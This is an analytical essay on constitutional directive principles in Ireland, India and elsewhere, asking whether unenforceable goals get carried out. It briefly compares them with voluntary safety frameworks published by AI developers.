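# Do Unenforceable Goals Get Carried Out? Constitutional Directive Principles and Voluntary AI Safety Commitments

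## What directive principles are and what it means to carry one out

A directive principle is a constitutional provision that directs the state to pursue a goal but that nobody can directly enforce in court. Typical goals are free schooling, decent working conditions, a fairer distribution of wealth and a healthy environment. A citizen who thinks the government has neglected one of these goals can complain to a member of parliament or vote for the opposition but, unlike the holder of an enforceable right, cannot sue. Lawyers call a matter that courts can decide and enforce "justiciable", and directive principles are designed not to be.

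Ireland adopted the first set of provisions called directive principles in its 1937 constitution. India followed in 1950 and helped popularise them among former colonies. The Irish provisions are almost ninety years old, so there is a long record of what happens when a state writes down a goal with no legal penalty for missing it.

### The Irish and Indian texts

Article 45 of the Irish Constitution, which the Corpus of Electronic Texts at University College Cork reproduces in full, sets out principles for the "general guidance" of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament. Applying them in lawmaking is "exclusively" parliament's responsibility, and they "shall not be cognisable by any Court". The state is to strive for a social order in which "justice and charity" shape national institutions. It is to direct its policy towards securing an adequate livelihood for citizens through their work, a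 distribution of resources that serves the common good, and control of credit for the welfare of the whole people. It is also to prevent a few individuals from gaining control of essential commodities, and to establish as many families on the land as circumstances allow. Other clauses pledge support for "the infirm, the widow, the orphan, and the aged" and protection for workers' health.

India's principles fill Part IV of its constitution. Under Article 37, no court may enforce them. They are "nevertheless fundamental in the governance of the country", and the state has a duty to apply them when it makes laws. This wording is stronger than Ireland's, which refers to guidance rather than duty.

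India's Constituent Assembly, the body that wrote the constitution, debated this sentence on 19 November 1948. According to the summary in *Application of the principles contained in this Part*, one member moved an amendment to give the principles legal force, arguing that without it they were merely pious wishes. He said that colonial governments had ignored social and economic needs and that independent India must not do the same. Another member replied that legislatures could not ignore or violate principles that stood in the constitutional text. The Assembly adopted the article unchanged. Neither man had much evidence, because Ireland's directive principles were then only eleven years old.

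### Why Ireland's drafters kept judges away

The Irish goals drew heavily on Catholic social teaching, above all *Quadragesimo Anno*, a 1931 encyclical in which Pope Pius XI looked for a path between individualism and collectivism. *Directive Principles, Political Constitutionalism, and Constitutional Culture* (Kenny and Musgrove McCann, 2022) recounts that an earlier draft placed the goals among the enforceable articles, as part of the protection of private property. Civil service departments attacked the draft, arguing that the wording was too vague and that nobody could predict how judges would interpret it. The Department of Finance warned that such clauses might oblige the state to do "a number of vague and undefined things" and would "recoil like a boomerang on the Government of some future day".

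A paper on the drafting files published by History Hub, an Irish history website, describes the department's other complaints. J. J. MacElligott, who put the department's case, thought many of the provisions unnecessary. The state already paid pensions to the old, the blind, widows and orphans without any constitutional instruction to do so. He also objected that the land clause, which called for settling as many families as practicable, contradicted the government's policy of creating viable holdings of twenty-five acres. So before Article 45 existed, one of its critics had identified in it some goals that the state was already pursuing and one that it did not mean to pursue.

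Civil servants then circulated a memorandum titled "Suggested Method of Dealing with Certain Directive Principles". They proposed separating the articles that carried legal redress from those that only stated guiding principles, and avoiding the term "personal rights" for the latter because "a 'right' implies legal redress". Land redistribution and the control of credit ended up among the unenforceable principles. Éamon de Valera, who headed the government and was the constitution's chief architect, described the result as a "constant reminder to the legislature of the direction in which it should work".

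Historians and lawyers emphasize different causes. The History Hub paper attributes the demotion to economic power, especially the ties between the Department of Finance and the banks. Kenny and Musgrove McCann put more weight on the fear of what judges would do with vague clauses. The two explanations are compatible, since an official who fears the cost of a promise has good reason to keep it out of court. The Irish barrister and politician Michael McDowell is surely right that the split was deliberate. Not every social goal moved, since free primary education stayed outside the directive principles, in Article 42, where the state "shall provide" for it.

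### How the device spread

Ireland's drafters had partial models in the German constitution of 1919 and the Spanish one of 1931. Both contained social and economic aims, though the German text lacked the Irish mechanism of an article reserved for parliament. That mechanism spread from Ireland to Burma in 1947, to India in 1950 and then widely across Asia and Africa. Khaitan (2019), in *Constitutional Directives*, counts "36-odd" constitutions with such provisions, most recently Nepal's of 2015.

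That figure counts constitutions rather than countries. Nepal appears three times, Nigeria and Thailand twice each, and the list also includes Zanzibar, Somaliland and the Tibetan government in exile. Khaitan leaves out the constitutions of federal units, the unenforceable "positive rights" of communist states, and clauses that work like directive principles without the label, such as section 36 of Canada's Constitution Act of 1982. Different criteria would give a different total. "Some three dozen" is a fair description as long as it isn't read as the number of countries that have directive principles in force today.

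All 36 texts set a goal of securing some social minimum, for example in health care, education or nutrition. About 15 also direct the state to redistribute income and wealth. Other provisions concern national unity, language, religion or, in India, the slaughter of cows.

According to Khaitan, directive principles became popular in former British colonies because the founders wanted to do more than end the denial of civil liberties. They had inherited deep poverty and inequality, and they wanted constitutions that committed the new states to removing them. He adds that many of these states fell short of this aim, but he treats that failure as separate from the constitutional design.

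### Unenforceable, non-binding and vague

Critics of written goals often treat three different complaints as one. A provision is unenforceable if no court will order anyone to comply with it. It is non-binding if the party it addresses has no duty to comply. It is vague if people cannot tell what counts as complying with it. A provision can have any one of these properties without the others.

Khaitan argues that directive principles bind the state, even though nobody can take it to court for ignoring them. He borrows an example from the legal theorist Hans Kelsen, in which a conscript has a legal duty to perform military service but no particular person has a right to that service. A directive principle likewise imposes a duty on the state without giving its beneficiaries a claim. This duty makes it different from a provision that only permits legislation, such as section 22 of South Africa's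 constitution, under which the practice of a trade or profession "may be regulated by law". A parliament breaches the constitution if it ignores a directive principle, but not if it never passes a law that section 22 permits.

Lael Weis, a legal scholar whose 2017 article revived interest in the subject, concedes that the mechanisms for making these obligations bind are "weak at best" (quoted in Kenny and Musgrove McCann). At least on paper, the duty still applies whichever party is in power, and it lets an opponent accuse the government of neglecting the constitution, not merely of choosing a bad policy. The claim that directive principles bind is easier to defend for India than for Ireland. India's Article 37 contains the word "duty", while the opening of Ireland's Article 45 offers only guidance, although the article's individual clauses do use "shall".

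The bar on enforcement rules out only lawsuits over a breach of the directive principle itself. In Khaitan's view, a judge may still consult a directive principle on equality when deciding whether a land reform law restricts property for a legitimate purpose.

How vague a provision is does not determine whether courts can enforce it. Section 18 of Nigeria's 1999 constitution directs the government to provide free, compulsory and universal primary education, along with free secondary schooling, free university education and a free adult literacy programme. Khaitan classes this as a directive principle even though it is quite specific. Courts elsewhere routinely enforce guarantees of liberty and equality whose meaning is far less certain. South African courts have declined to enforce an environmental protection clause in the bill of rights, although they could have enforced it as worded. Khaitan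 concludes that legal practice, not sentence structure, determines whether a provision is a right or a directive principle. If he is correct, the Irish departments had a reasonable complaint about vagueness but did not have to choose the remedy they did. The drafters could have written more precise clauses and left them enforceable.

Many corporate pledges combine these properties differently. A company that promises to halve its emissions by a given year has set a more precise goal than any in Article 45. It usually has no legal duty to reach it, and nobody can sue if it fails, unless a contract or statute attaches a consequence. The company can also drop the pledge with a press release, whereas Ireland can delete a directive principle only by amending its constitution, which requires a referendum.

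### Goals, duties and postponed decisions

Khaitan explains these provisions by first distinguishing goals from rules of conduct. Article 44 of the Irish Constitution, for example, requires the state to "respect and honour religion", which is a rule about how it behaves. Article 45 requires it to promote welfare and secure livelihoods, which are results for it to bring about. A rule of conduct applies in full as soon as it is in force, and it would be odd to require a state to start respecting equality in ten years. A goal can have a deadline, or a state can work towards it in stages.

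Khaitan finds two duties in a directive principle. The duty to endeavour requires the state to start trying at once, and the duty to achieve requires it to reach the goal by some later date, which the text may or may not specify.

The two duties differ in how easily an observer can detect a breach. A government violates the duty to endeavour if it does nothing towards the goal or acts against it. To detect a breach of the duty to achieve, an observer needs a recognisable end point and a date. Some directive principles have a recognisable end point, such as India's adoption of a uniform civil code (a single law of marriage, inheritance and the like for all religions), but few have a date. Article 45 of the Irish Constitution sets no date, so an Irish government can always say that the time for full achievement has not yet come.

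Khaitan also divides any practical decision into four questions: whether to act, what the action should achieve, how to go about it, and when. The framers of a constitution could leave all four to later politicians, but with a directive principle they usually settle whether to act and what to achieve, and leave open how and when. Khaitan calls this partial deferral. By contrast, a clause in Iraq's 2005 constitution requires the state to regulate citizenship by law but leaves open whether the rules should be generous or strict, so parliament must act but may choose its own aim.

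Partial deferral makes agreement easier. Groups that cannot settle a dispute while writing a constitution can record the goal and leave the fight to ordinary politics, where a loss is easier to reverse. India's framers handled some of their most divisive questions this way, including the uniform civil code. When a directive principle lies dormant for decades, that may be what some of its signatories wanted, so dormancy does not necessarily mean the device has failed.

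### Invocation, enactment and outcome

Carrying out a directive principle can mean at least three things. The lowest level is invocation, when a politician, party or official cites the goal in debate. The next is enactment, when the state turns the goal into law or policy. The highest is outcome, when the world changes in the way the principle describes.

Each level can occur without the others. A deputy may cite the constitution in a debate that leads to no law, a legislature may pass a law that no one administers, and an outcome may come about without anyone mentioning the text. Counting mentions is therefore a risky way to measure influence. Kenny and Musgrove McCann, who searched more than eighty years of Irish parliamentary debates for references to Article 45, acknowledge that the principles might have shaped politicians' thinking without being mentioned in the record. They also excluded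 references in which speakers were only debating whether the principles were adequate, because those speakers were not using the principles.

Even when a principle succeeds completely at all three levels, it passes the counterfactual test only if the result would not have happened without the text. Irish pensions fail this test. They satisfy the pledge to support widows, orphans and the aged, but MacElligott could point to them before the pledge was in force, so it cannot have produced them. The pledge might have protected them from later cuts, but that would need separate evidence.

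The test is hard to apply because countries do not adopt constitutional goals at random. Kenny and Musgrove McCann observe that an idea must be present in political life before anyone writes it into a constitution. The text may be redundant if support for the idea is already strong, and may be unable to create support where it is missing. A simple comparison of countries with and without a given goal will therefore reflect differences in prior support as well as any effect of the text.

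### Free schooling, worked through

India's original directive principle on education is a good example because it is unusually exact. According to *Provision for early childhood care and education*, the 1948 draft opened with the words "Every citizen is entitled to free primary education" and then directed the state to endeavour to provide free and compulsory education for all children up to the age of fourteen within ten years. On 23 November 1948, a member of the Assembly objected that the opening read like an enforceable right, and the Assembly removed it. The Assembly declined to narrow "education" to "primary education" because another draft article barred children under fourteen from employment, and the drafters wanted those children in some kind of school. The remaining text became Article 45, coincidentally the same number as the Irish article.

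In Khaitan's terms, the framers settled whether India should act and what it should achieve, but not how. They did not specify who would build and run the schools, who would pay, or what would happen to parents who kept their children at home. They went further than most framers on when, setting a limit of ten years from the constitution's commencement in January 1950. The state therefore had a duty to endeavour from that month and a duty to achieve the goal by January 1960. A child still out of school after that date was evidence of a breach, but Article 37 prevented the child's parents from suing over it.

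Article 45 illustrates all three levels. A minister who cites it to ask for a larger budget has invoked the goal. A state legislature that makes attendance compulsory has enacted it. The outcome is children attending school, free of charge, until they turn fourteen. A bill before the Parliament of India (1996) describes invocation and enactment without the outcome. Its sponsor invoked Article 45, called it a "dead letter" long after the ten years had run out, and complained that a number of state legislatures had passed laws on the subject that nobody implemented. A sponsor has an interest in making the problem sound bad, so the phrase is not a measurement.

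Even if enrolment had risen steeply after 1950, the counterfactual test would still require evidence that Article 45 caused the rise. Governments without such a clause built schools in the same decades, and a newly independent democracy had its own reasons to build them. A persuasive case would need more evidence, such as a break in the trend that other causes don't explain, a similar country that lacked the goal and did worse, or records in which officials cited Article 45 as their reason for spending money they would otherwise have kept.

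A 2002 amendment complicates the test further, because it turned the goal into an enforceable right for children aged six to fourteen. Under the new Article 21A, which *Right to education* reproduces, the state "shall provide" schooling rather than endeavour to provide it. Gains under that article don't show clearly what an unenforceable goal can achieve, because courts can enforce the right. The directive principle may still have contributed to those gains, if half a century of failure to meet it helped bring about the amendment.

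### Three views, and a newer kind of promise

Scholars and politicians have drawn three main conclusions about unenforceable goals. The first is that they go unrealised, because those in power lose nothing by neglecting them. The second is that they work through politics, because voters, legislators and journalists can hold a government to a text it cannot easily disown. The third is that they only reveal existing commitment, so a state that honours its directive principles would have done much the same without them.

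Developers of advanced AI now make promises that raise the same question. Several have published frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. The law mostly does not penalize a company for departing from its framework. These are aspirational commitments, and they are weaker than directive principles in at least one respect, because the company that wrote the framework can also rewrite it. Outsiders can often see that a company ran the safety tests it promised. They have much more difficulty knowing whether it would have run those tests anyway, and whether the promise will still affect its conduct when keeping it means delaying a profitable release.

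## The view that unenforceable goals go unrealised

Members of India's Constituent Assembly argued against unenforceable goals before the country had adopted any. On 19 November 1948 Syed Karimuddin moved to strike the word "Directive" from the heading of the chapter on directive principles. He wanted the principles to be mandatory so that the state could put them into operation within ten years, and said they were "meaningless" if they did not bind the state. Naziruddin Ahmad supported him, comparing the principles to New Year resolutions that people break on 2 January (Constituent Assembly of India, *Constituent Assembly Debates*, 1948). He added that a constitution that listed such obvious wishes might as well tell people to get up early and be kind to their neighbours.

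K. T. Shah argued the point at greatest length. He moved an amendment to make the principles obligations of the state, enforceable by whatever authority the law on each subject named. He thought the draft resembled "a cheque on a bank payable when able", and doubted that its drafters would allow such an instrument in commercial law. A cheque is useful because the bank has to pay it. If the bank may first decide whether it can spare the money, the holder has to rely on the bank's goodwill.

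Shah also answered the objection that a poor country could not afford binding promises. When Gopal Krishna Gokhale proposed compulsory primary education under British rule, officials replied that three crore rupees (30 million) over ten years was too much. Within four years, Shah said, the same government was spending more than ten times that sum on a war. He concluded that "circumstances will never permit until you compel them to permit you".

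### What Krishnamachari meant by a dustbin

T. T. Krishnamachari made a similar-sounding but narrower complaint when he called the chapter "a veritable dust-bin of sentiment" in the official report of the Constituent Assembly of India (1948) for 24 November. B. R. Ambedkar, who chaired the committee that drafted the constitution, had just proposed a new principle requiring the state to separate the judiciary from the executive within three years. Krishnamachari said that members had put so many of their pet causes into the chapter that Ambedkar evidently felt free to add his own.

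Krishnamachari accepted stating the goal, and said that a bare expression of the framers' wishes was "quite enough", but he objected to the deadline. He said that provincial governments could ignore it, and that a date they were likely to miss would only induce them to "flout the Constitution". He and Shah made the same prediction about officials, but Shah wanted to add legal force while Krishnamachari wanted to remove the date.

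Ambedkar moved to delete the deadline the next day, partly because some members feared that governments would do nothing until the third year. H. N. Kunzru opposed the deletion. In the Constituent Assembly of India's *Constituent Assembly Debates On 25 November, 1948* (1948), he said that he attached "no value" to any of the directive principles, but warned that dropping the date would make officials and the public think the reform could wait. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if changing unenforceable wording can alter what officials treat as urgent, the wording has some value. Kunzru's best defence is that publicly dropping a deadline does harm that never setting one would not have done, and he did say that matters would have been simpler if the Assembly had never adopted it.

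### Usman, Okere and later critics

Writers continued to dismiss directive principles after decades of experience with them. Zasloff (2023), in *The Emerging Civil Right to Counsel in India*, collects several examples, including the constitutional commentator H. M. Seervai's remark that directive principles are "not law at all". Jeffrey Usman titled a 2007 article *Non-Justiciable Directive Principles: A Constitutional Design Defect*. Khaitan, in *Securing Losers' Consent for India's Constitution*, cites Usman as the harshest example of a literature that dismisses these provisions largely because courts cannot enforce them.

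Calling something a design defect means more than saying it has failed. A goal can go unmet because a country is poor or its ministers are lazy. If the design is at fault, the goal will go unmet even with adequate money and ordinary ministers, because the framers gave the state an instruction and removed the means of enforcing it.

B. Obinna Okere, writing in 1983 about Nigeria's directive principles, made a more limited complaint. According to Khaitan, he regretted that Nigeria lacked even a body like France's Conseil constitutionnel, which can review a bill against the constitution before it becomes law. Nigeria's courts could not fill the gap. *Justiciability of Socioeconomic Rights in Nigeria and Its Critics* quotes the clause that keeps them out from the 1999 constitution. It bars judges from considering whether any act, omission, law or judicial decision conforms to the principles,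 unless the constitution provides otherwise. Okere's complaint leaves room for a remedy short of lawsuits, such as a council that could only publish its findings but would still make neglect more embarrassing.

### The argument in steps

The critics' reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Officials have aims of their own, which often differ from the goals in the constitution.
2. A written goal changes what officials do only if missing it costs them something.
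3. When no court can enforce the goal, missing it costs them little.
4. So officials give up the goal when it competes with something that is costly to neglect.

The economists Minkler and Prakash (2015), in *The Role of Constitutions on Poverty*, also assume that policymakers will indulge their own preferences unless something stops them. They accept that many officials want to reduce poverty and will act without being compelled. Constitutional rules matter for the others because they prevent some of the choices those officials would otherwise make, provided that rights holders can press their claims and win.

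In economic terms, an enforceable right is a hard constraint, meaning an official cannot choose to fall short of the goal. A directive principle is a soft constraint, meaning the official can fall short but may be penalised. Let b be what the official gains by neglecting the goal, c the penalty for neglect, and p the chance that anyone imposes the penalty. A self-interested official neglects the goal whenever b is greater than p × c. If p or c is zero, the official behaves as if nobody had written the goal down. Minkler and Prakash's cross-country statistics fit this prediction. They found that enforceable social rights were associated with lower poverty, but found no such association for directive principles.

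Legal aid in India supports the critics' view. Article 39A, a directive principle that Indira Gandhi's government added during the Emergency of the 1970s, tells the state to provide free legal aid so that poverty does not deny anyone justice. Zasloff reports that no member of the lower house mentioned it in the debates on the amendment, quite possibly because they thought it would have no force. In criminal cases, judges soon combined it with the enforceable right to life and liberty, and by 1986 the chief justice could call free counsel for the accused "settled law". Legal aid in civil cases depended on parliament, which took a decade to pass a statute and left the funding to annual votes. The national legal services authority received 150 crore rupees in 2018–19, less than 20 million dollars for 1.35 billion people. The allocation then fell to 140 crore, and the law ministry later asked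 for only 100 crore.

So the part of the goal that judges took up became a right within about ten years, while the part left to politicians got a statute and a shrinking budget. The comparison is imperfect because a defendant facing prison has a stronger claim to a lawyer than most civil litigants, whatever the constitution says, and a formal right to counsel doesn't guarantee a competent lawyer. Zasloff also wants judges to fund civil legal aid themselves, so he has reason to stress parliament's failure.

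The same episode weakens one common defence of directive principles. Khaitan asks why so many framers would adopt them, and why India would keep adding more, if they were useless. A critic can reply that politicians like making promises they don't have to keep. That would explain the principles' popularity, and a clause that passes without debate is hardly evidence that legislators expected much from it.

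### Costs that do not come from courts

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that officials suffer little for missing an unenforceable goal. Courts are only one way to hold them to account. M. Ananthasayanam Ayyangar told the Assembly that elections were "the real sanction", because voters could refuse to return politicians who ignored public opinion. Ambedkar, too, relied on politics to hold governments to the principles. Shah had considered this and thought periodic elections were not enough. He had a point, since voters judge a government's whole record at once and may never consider its performance on one article.

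Ayyangar also questioned how much courts could add. He asked who would carry out the decree if the state failed to provide schooling within ten years and a court ruled against it, since a court officer could not imprison the ministers and install new ones. His argument proves less than he wanted, because governments obey many expensive judgments without any such threat. But that obedience depends on political habit and public expectation, which might also support a duty that no judge can enforce.

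Shah himself gave an example of such a duty. Citing the nineteenth-century writer Walter Bagehot, he observed that the British Parliament votes money to the Crown every year and nobody can legally compel the Crown to spend it. He added that no minister in his senses would suggest leaving it unspent. Shah meant this as proof that everything depends on resolve, but it is also a counterexample to the idea that people honour only duties that courts enforce. Spending votes do have advantages that most directive principles lack: they are specific, they recur annually, and the parliament that passes them can remove ministers who disregard them.

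Even the bar on court enforcement is less complete than the critics' argument requires. Atupare (2014) concludes from Ghanaian and Nigerian case law that judges in both countries may give directive principles indirect effect.

None of this shows that political penalties are usually large enough to get unenforceable goals carried out. Their size has to be measured for each country and goal, because a critic cannot infer it from the fact that no one can sue.

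### Enforceable rights that governments also neglect

The contrast between hard and soft constraints exaggerates what courts achieve. In South Africa's *Grootboom* case of 2000, Irene Grootboom won a decision that required the state to create a housing programme, but Minkler and Prakash note that she and many of her neighbours still went without adequate housing for years. They also cite Shankar and Mehta's count of Indian litigation, which found 382 cases on health and education at High Court level or above between 1950 and 2008. Claimants won 81 per cent of them, but where governments carried out the judgments, the beneficiaries were mostly lower-middle or middle class rather than very poor.

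Courts enforce rights more effectively when the state already has the means to comply. In Brazil, judges who ordered the government to supply medicines could rely on existing clinics and hospitals. An order that requires new buildings and staff demands more of officials who may not want to cooperate. The penalty for breaching an enforceable right is therefore also uncertain, and p, as used above, can be well below one.

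This makes the difference between the two kinds of provision smaller but does not remove it. South Africa's right of access to health care changed government policy on treatment for AIDS patients, and a judgment that officials obey slowly may still move them more than a goal they can ignore. The critics can argue that courts usually make neglect harder, but not that enforceable rights get carried out while directive principles do not.

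### Whether a written goal can do harm

Some critics go further and argue that an unenforceable goal is worse than none. Shah complained that the draft left the state "exempted, exonerated and excused" from the duties in the chapter, and that it encouraged the executive to act only at its own convenience. A minister facing a demand for schools, for example, could reply that the constitution already commits the state to them but requires it only to try.

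A second charge is that a weak provision takes the place of a strong one. *Making Chapter II of the Constitution Justiciable* (2022), an article in the Nigerian newspaper ThisDay, quotes a critic who traces Nigeria's chapter of directive principles to pressure from a minority report. The critic calls the chapter a "backhanded response" that its makers "cynically" kept out of court. On this account, reformers asked for a substantial provision and got one that only looked substantial.

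Neglect alone cannot establish either charge, because a provision that was merely useless would also be neglected. Showing harm requires evidence that people ended up worse off than they would have been without the provision. If goals excuse inaction, officials should cite the lack of a deadline or legal force when they refuse to act, and progress should slow after adoption compared with similar countries that adopted no such goals. If goals replace rights, the drafting records should show that an enforceable version had enough support to pass until someone proposed the weaker one.

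The Indian debates contain little evidence that unenforceable principles replaced enforceable ones. The Assembly voted down Shah's amendment. Another member, Shibban Lal Saxena, had given notice of a compromise to make the principles enforceable after ten years, but he did not move it, saying that a rigid time limit might create difficulties. Ambedkar admitted that he had deliberately kept the separation of judges from the executive out of the fundamental rights, where it would have been obligatory at once. But members who objected to a three-year deadline in an unenforceable clause were unlikely to accept an immediate duty. Ireland offers a closer example of replacement, since an earlier draft of its constitution placed social goals among the enforceable articles. Even there, the departments that attacked the draft might have had the goals deleted if nobody had proposed a separate, unenforceable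 section.

Khaitan's point that postponing a dispute makes agreement easier also counts against the charge that directive principles take the place of enforceable rights. In India, socialists, followers of Gandhi and cultural nationalists found little of what they wanted in the draft constitution. Directive principles gave them enough hope of later victories to accept it, without conceding so much that their opponents walked away. If he is right, critics who compare these clauses with enforceable rights are assuming an alternative that was never available.

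Khaitan applies his argument to the most deeply contested principles and counts social rights among the least contested, which helps Shah. The argument explains the weak wording on cow slaughter much better than the weak wording on schooling, a goal that almost nobody in the Assembly opposed. Khaitan writes that Ambedkar himself would have preferred fully enforceable social rights. Ayyangar's doubts about courts and other members' worries about money may have been good reasons to reject such rights, but they are separate from the need to hold a divided country together.

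The cow slaughter clause also shows that a bargain over unenforceable wording can harm people who were not part of it. Z. H. Lari, a Muslim member, asked the majority to put a ban openly among the fundamental rights if it wanted one, so that Muslims would know where they stood. He said that at the last Bakrid festival, officials in his province had used emergency orders that led to arrests. The Assembly chose a directive principle instead. Lari's worry was the reverse of Shah's, because he expected some provincial governments to act on the goal, perhaps without ever passing a clear law.

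## The view that they work through politics rather than courts

B. R. Ambedkar defended directive principles in November 1948 by arguing that a government that ignored them would have to answer to voters, though not to judges. He did not consider them optional, and *Directive Principles and the Expressive Accommodation of Ideological Dissenters* (Khaitan 2018) quotes him telling the Constituent Assembly that future legislatures and executives should "not merely pay lip service" to the principles but base all their actions on them.

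In Ambedkar's argument, voters would use elections to choose between methods of pursuing the principles as well as to punish neglect. Socialist members wanted the chapter to specify the means of reaching what he called economic democracy, such as nationalised industry. He refused because there were several possible routes, and the drafters had deliberately left room for people of different views to persuade the electorate that theirs "is the best way of reaching economic democracy".

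These two jobs conflict because the freedom Ambedkar wanted for future parliaments also gave them more ways to excuse themselves. Anyone can see when a government has done nothing about wages. But if it has cut taxes on employers and claims that wages will rise as a result, voters have to judge an economic theory before deciding whether the government has neglected the constitution.

### Parliament as the intended enforcer

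Weis (2017), in *Constitutional directive principles*, develops the idea that politicians should carry out these provisions into a general theory. She argues that directive principles place binding duties on the state, and that their framers intend them to be carried out mainly through legislation. Weis (2018), in *Constitutional Theory and Boundary Problems*, contrasts this view with a "standard picture" in which judges define a society's fundamental values and make the state comply with them. Scholars who start from that picture tend to conclude that a duty no court enforces must be merely symbolic, or they look for ways that courts enforce it after all. Weis thinks both responses are mistaken, because the framers gave parliament the job of carrying out these duties.

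India's constitution, for example, directs the state to provide for maternity relief. If this were an enforceable constitutional right, a judge might have to decide how many weeks of leave it covers, whether farm labourers qualify and who pays. Under a directive principle, parliament answers those questions in a statute. A woman can then sue under the statute if her employer refuses, even though she could not have enforced the directive principle itself.

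Weis identifies shortage of money, lack of information and deep moral disagreement as reasons framers may prefer parliament. Khaitan finds that these reasons correspond closely to three groups of Indian principles. Almost everyone in the Assembly wanted free schooling and a living wage, but the country was poor. Most members wanted a fairer distribution of wealth but disagreed about which policies would produce it. On alcohol and cow slaughter, members disagreed about the goal itself.

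The theory also answers the objection that writing social goals into a constitution is undemocratic because it lets people who framed it decades ago dictate policy to people alive now. Khaitan points out that a directive principle takes effect only if a current parliament also agrees to act. He writes of the framers' authority that "while the past continues to oblige, it needs the present's permission to manifest itself". But this requirement also leaves the goals open to neglect, because parliament can refuse to act.

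Weis concedes, in the remark that Kenny and Musgrove McCann quote, that the means of making these duties binding are weak at best. Her theory explains what framers were trying to do when they kept judges from enforcing the duties, and why a lack of lawsuits is not in itself a defect. It leaves open the factual question of whether parliaments carry the duties out.

### How a clause might move a government

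Khaitan describes several ways in which directive principles can affect politics, drawing on India's experience and warning that other countries may differ.

One way directive principles can work through politics is by setting the agenda. A parliament has time for only a fraction of the subjects people want it to discuss, and Khaitan argues that a goal in the constitution needs less political interest than other goals to get a hearing. A backbencher who proposes more power for village councils does not first have to show that these councils are the state's business, because the constitution already directs the state to organise them. Somebody still has to want to raise the subject, however. Khaitan therefore thinks a directive principle matters in politics only if its goal is controversial and still largely unmet, since parties don't need constitutional support for a goal they all accept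 and won't bring up one they all reject.

That condition fits cow slaughter better than schooling. Khaitan assumes that politicians who all accept a goal will carry it out, but they may all approve of it and still prefer to spend the money elsewhere. India's goal of free education had almost no opponents in the Assembly, and the state still missed its ten-year deadline. Putting a popular but expensive goal in the constitution may do very little to get it carried out.

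Directive principles also give the opposition a standard to cite. In its 1989 manifesto the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party then in opposition, complained that "directive principles of state policy have been forgotten". Such an accusation works when the critic wants the goal, outsiders can recognise the breach, and enough voters respect the constitution for the government to lose support. The 1989 complaint was too general to test these conditions. The BJP's 2014 manifesto was more precise, promising to enact the uniform civil code that Article 44 describes. The party won that election, but four years later Khaitan wrote that India still had no such code. Manifestos show that parties expected constitutional language to appeal to somebody, but they are poor evidence that it changed votes or policy.

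A government can use the same language to defend a contested law. Suppose it takes land from large owners and gives it to tenants. If the owners call this an attack on their class, ministers can reply that the constitution directs the state to distribute material resources for the common good. That may win over a legislator who dislikes taking sides between landlords and tenants but is happy to be seen carrying out the constitution. The clause thus helps a government that already wants the law to keep its majority together. Khaitan's count of at least 131 Indian statutes that mention directive principles shows how common the practice is, although adding a citation to a bill takes only a sentence.

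If the landowners then go to court, judges may be less sympathetic to them than they would have been without the clause. Indian courts give extra deference to laws that pursue a directive principle, but do not exempt them from review altogether. This deference helps only when courts can strike down statutes, the law restricts an enforceable right, and parliament has already acted, so it does nothing for people whose parliament ignores the goal. Khaitan accepts that the hope of deference explains some of the citations in statutes, but it cannot explain those in manifestos, which no judge reviews.

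These effects fit the critics' inequality, in which an official neglects a goal when the gain from neglect, b, is greater than the expected penalty, p × c. Criticism from opponents raises p × c. Public legitimacy and judicial deference lower b, because they make a law easier to pass and defend, so an official gains less by dropping it. A directive principle could therefore change a close decision even if the penalty for neglect stayed small. It would rarely persuade officials who strongly opposed the goal or needed the money for something else.

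### Directives as the price of agreement

In his 2018 article, Khaitan argues that directive principles also help get people to accept a constitution in the first place, particularly groups that dissent from a draft because of their ideology. Ethnic and religious minorities often fear being permanently outvoted, so they ask for vetoes, reserved seats or a share of power. Ideological groups tend to believe that the people are on their side. They want the constitution to recognise their programme, and an assurance that it will not block that programme once they win.

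India's Constituent Assembly had three such groups. The socialists wanted public ownership of industry and a ban on private monopolies. The Gandhians wanted a country of self-governing, self-sufficient villages, without alcohol or cow slaughter. The cultural nationalists wanted Hindi as the national language and a state with an openly Hindu identity. Members often belonged to more than one group, and Khaitan admits his labels are loose. The 1948 draft disappointed all three. Mahavir Tyagi said he saw "nothing Gandhian" in it, and Ambedkar had made matters worse by describing the Indian village as "a den of ignorance".

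The leaders who defended the draft had reasons to take these complaints seriously. The Muslim League had boycotted the Assembly before Partition, with disastrous results. The Assembly was also indirectly elected, on a franchise restricted by property, tax and education, so each group could claim to speak for the real people of India against an unrepresentative elite.

The solution was to write part of each programme into the constitution as a directive principle. Khaitan calls the way the drafters softened these demands containment, and he finds three methods:

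- They diluted some demands. Several members wanted a clause that made villages both self-governing and economically self-sufficient. Ambedkar quickly accepted the version that mentioned only self-government. He also added the words "individual or" to a clause on co-operative cottage industries, so that it would cover private ones too.
- They made some demands an example of a broader goal that few people disputed. The ban on alcohol became one "particular" means of improving public health, and the ban on cow slaughter became part of organising agriculture on modern and scientific lines.
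- They qualified others. The state was to promote Hindi, but in a form that absorbed words and styles from Hindustani (a mixture of Hindi and Urdu) and other Indian languages. This was partly a response to Maulana Azad, a leading Muslim politician who had resigned from the drafting committee over the issue.

Placing a demand under a broader goal could change what the state has to do. On alcohol, Ambedkar told the Assembly that there was "no compulsion on the State to act on this principle", which contradicts his warning against lip service. Khaitan reconciles the two statements by arguing that the state has to restrict alcohol only when and so far as this serves public health. The cow slaughter debate gives this reading some support, since Thakur Das Bhargava argued for that clause on economic grounds and asked members not to treat it as a religious appeal. Syed Muhammad Saiadulla, a Muslim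 member, accused the clause's supporters of hiding a religious motive behind science. A simpler explanation of Ambedkar's inconsistency is that he was reassuring opponents of prohibition, and Khaitan accepts that Ambedkar was primarily a politician.

The drafters combined containment with deferral, which lowered the stakes for both sides in 1948. Supporters of a uniform civil code could say that the constitution supported their goal. Ambedkar told minorities who feared the code that parliament might begin with one that was "purely voluntary".

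The dissenters could accept postponement because they expected to win elections. India had never held an election in which every adult could vote, so they had no past results to discourage them. Khaitan suggests that an assembly elected by all adults might have found agreement harder, because a group that had just lost badly would have had little reason to trust future elections. For the same reason, he thinks directive principles will satisfy only dissenters who see some chance of gaining power, at least in part of the country.

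### Did the bargain work?

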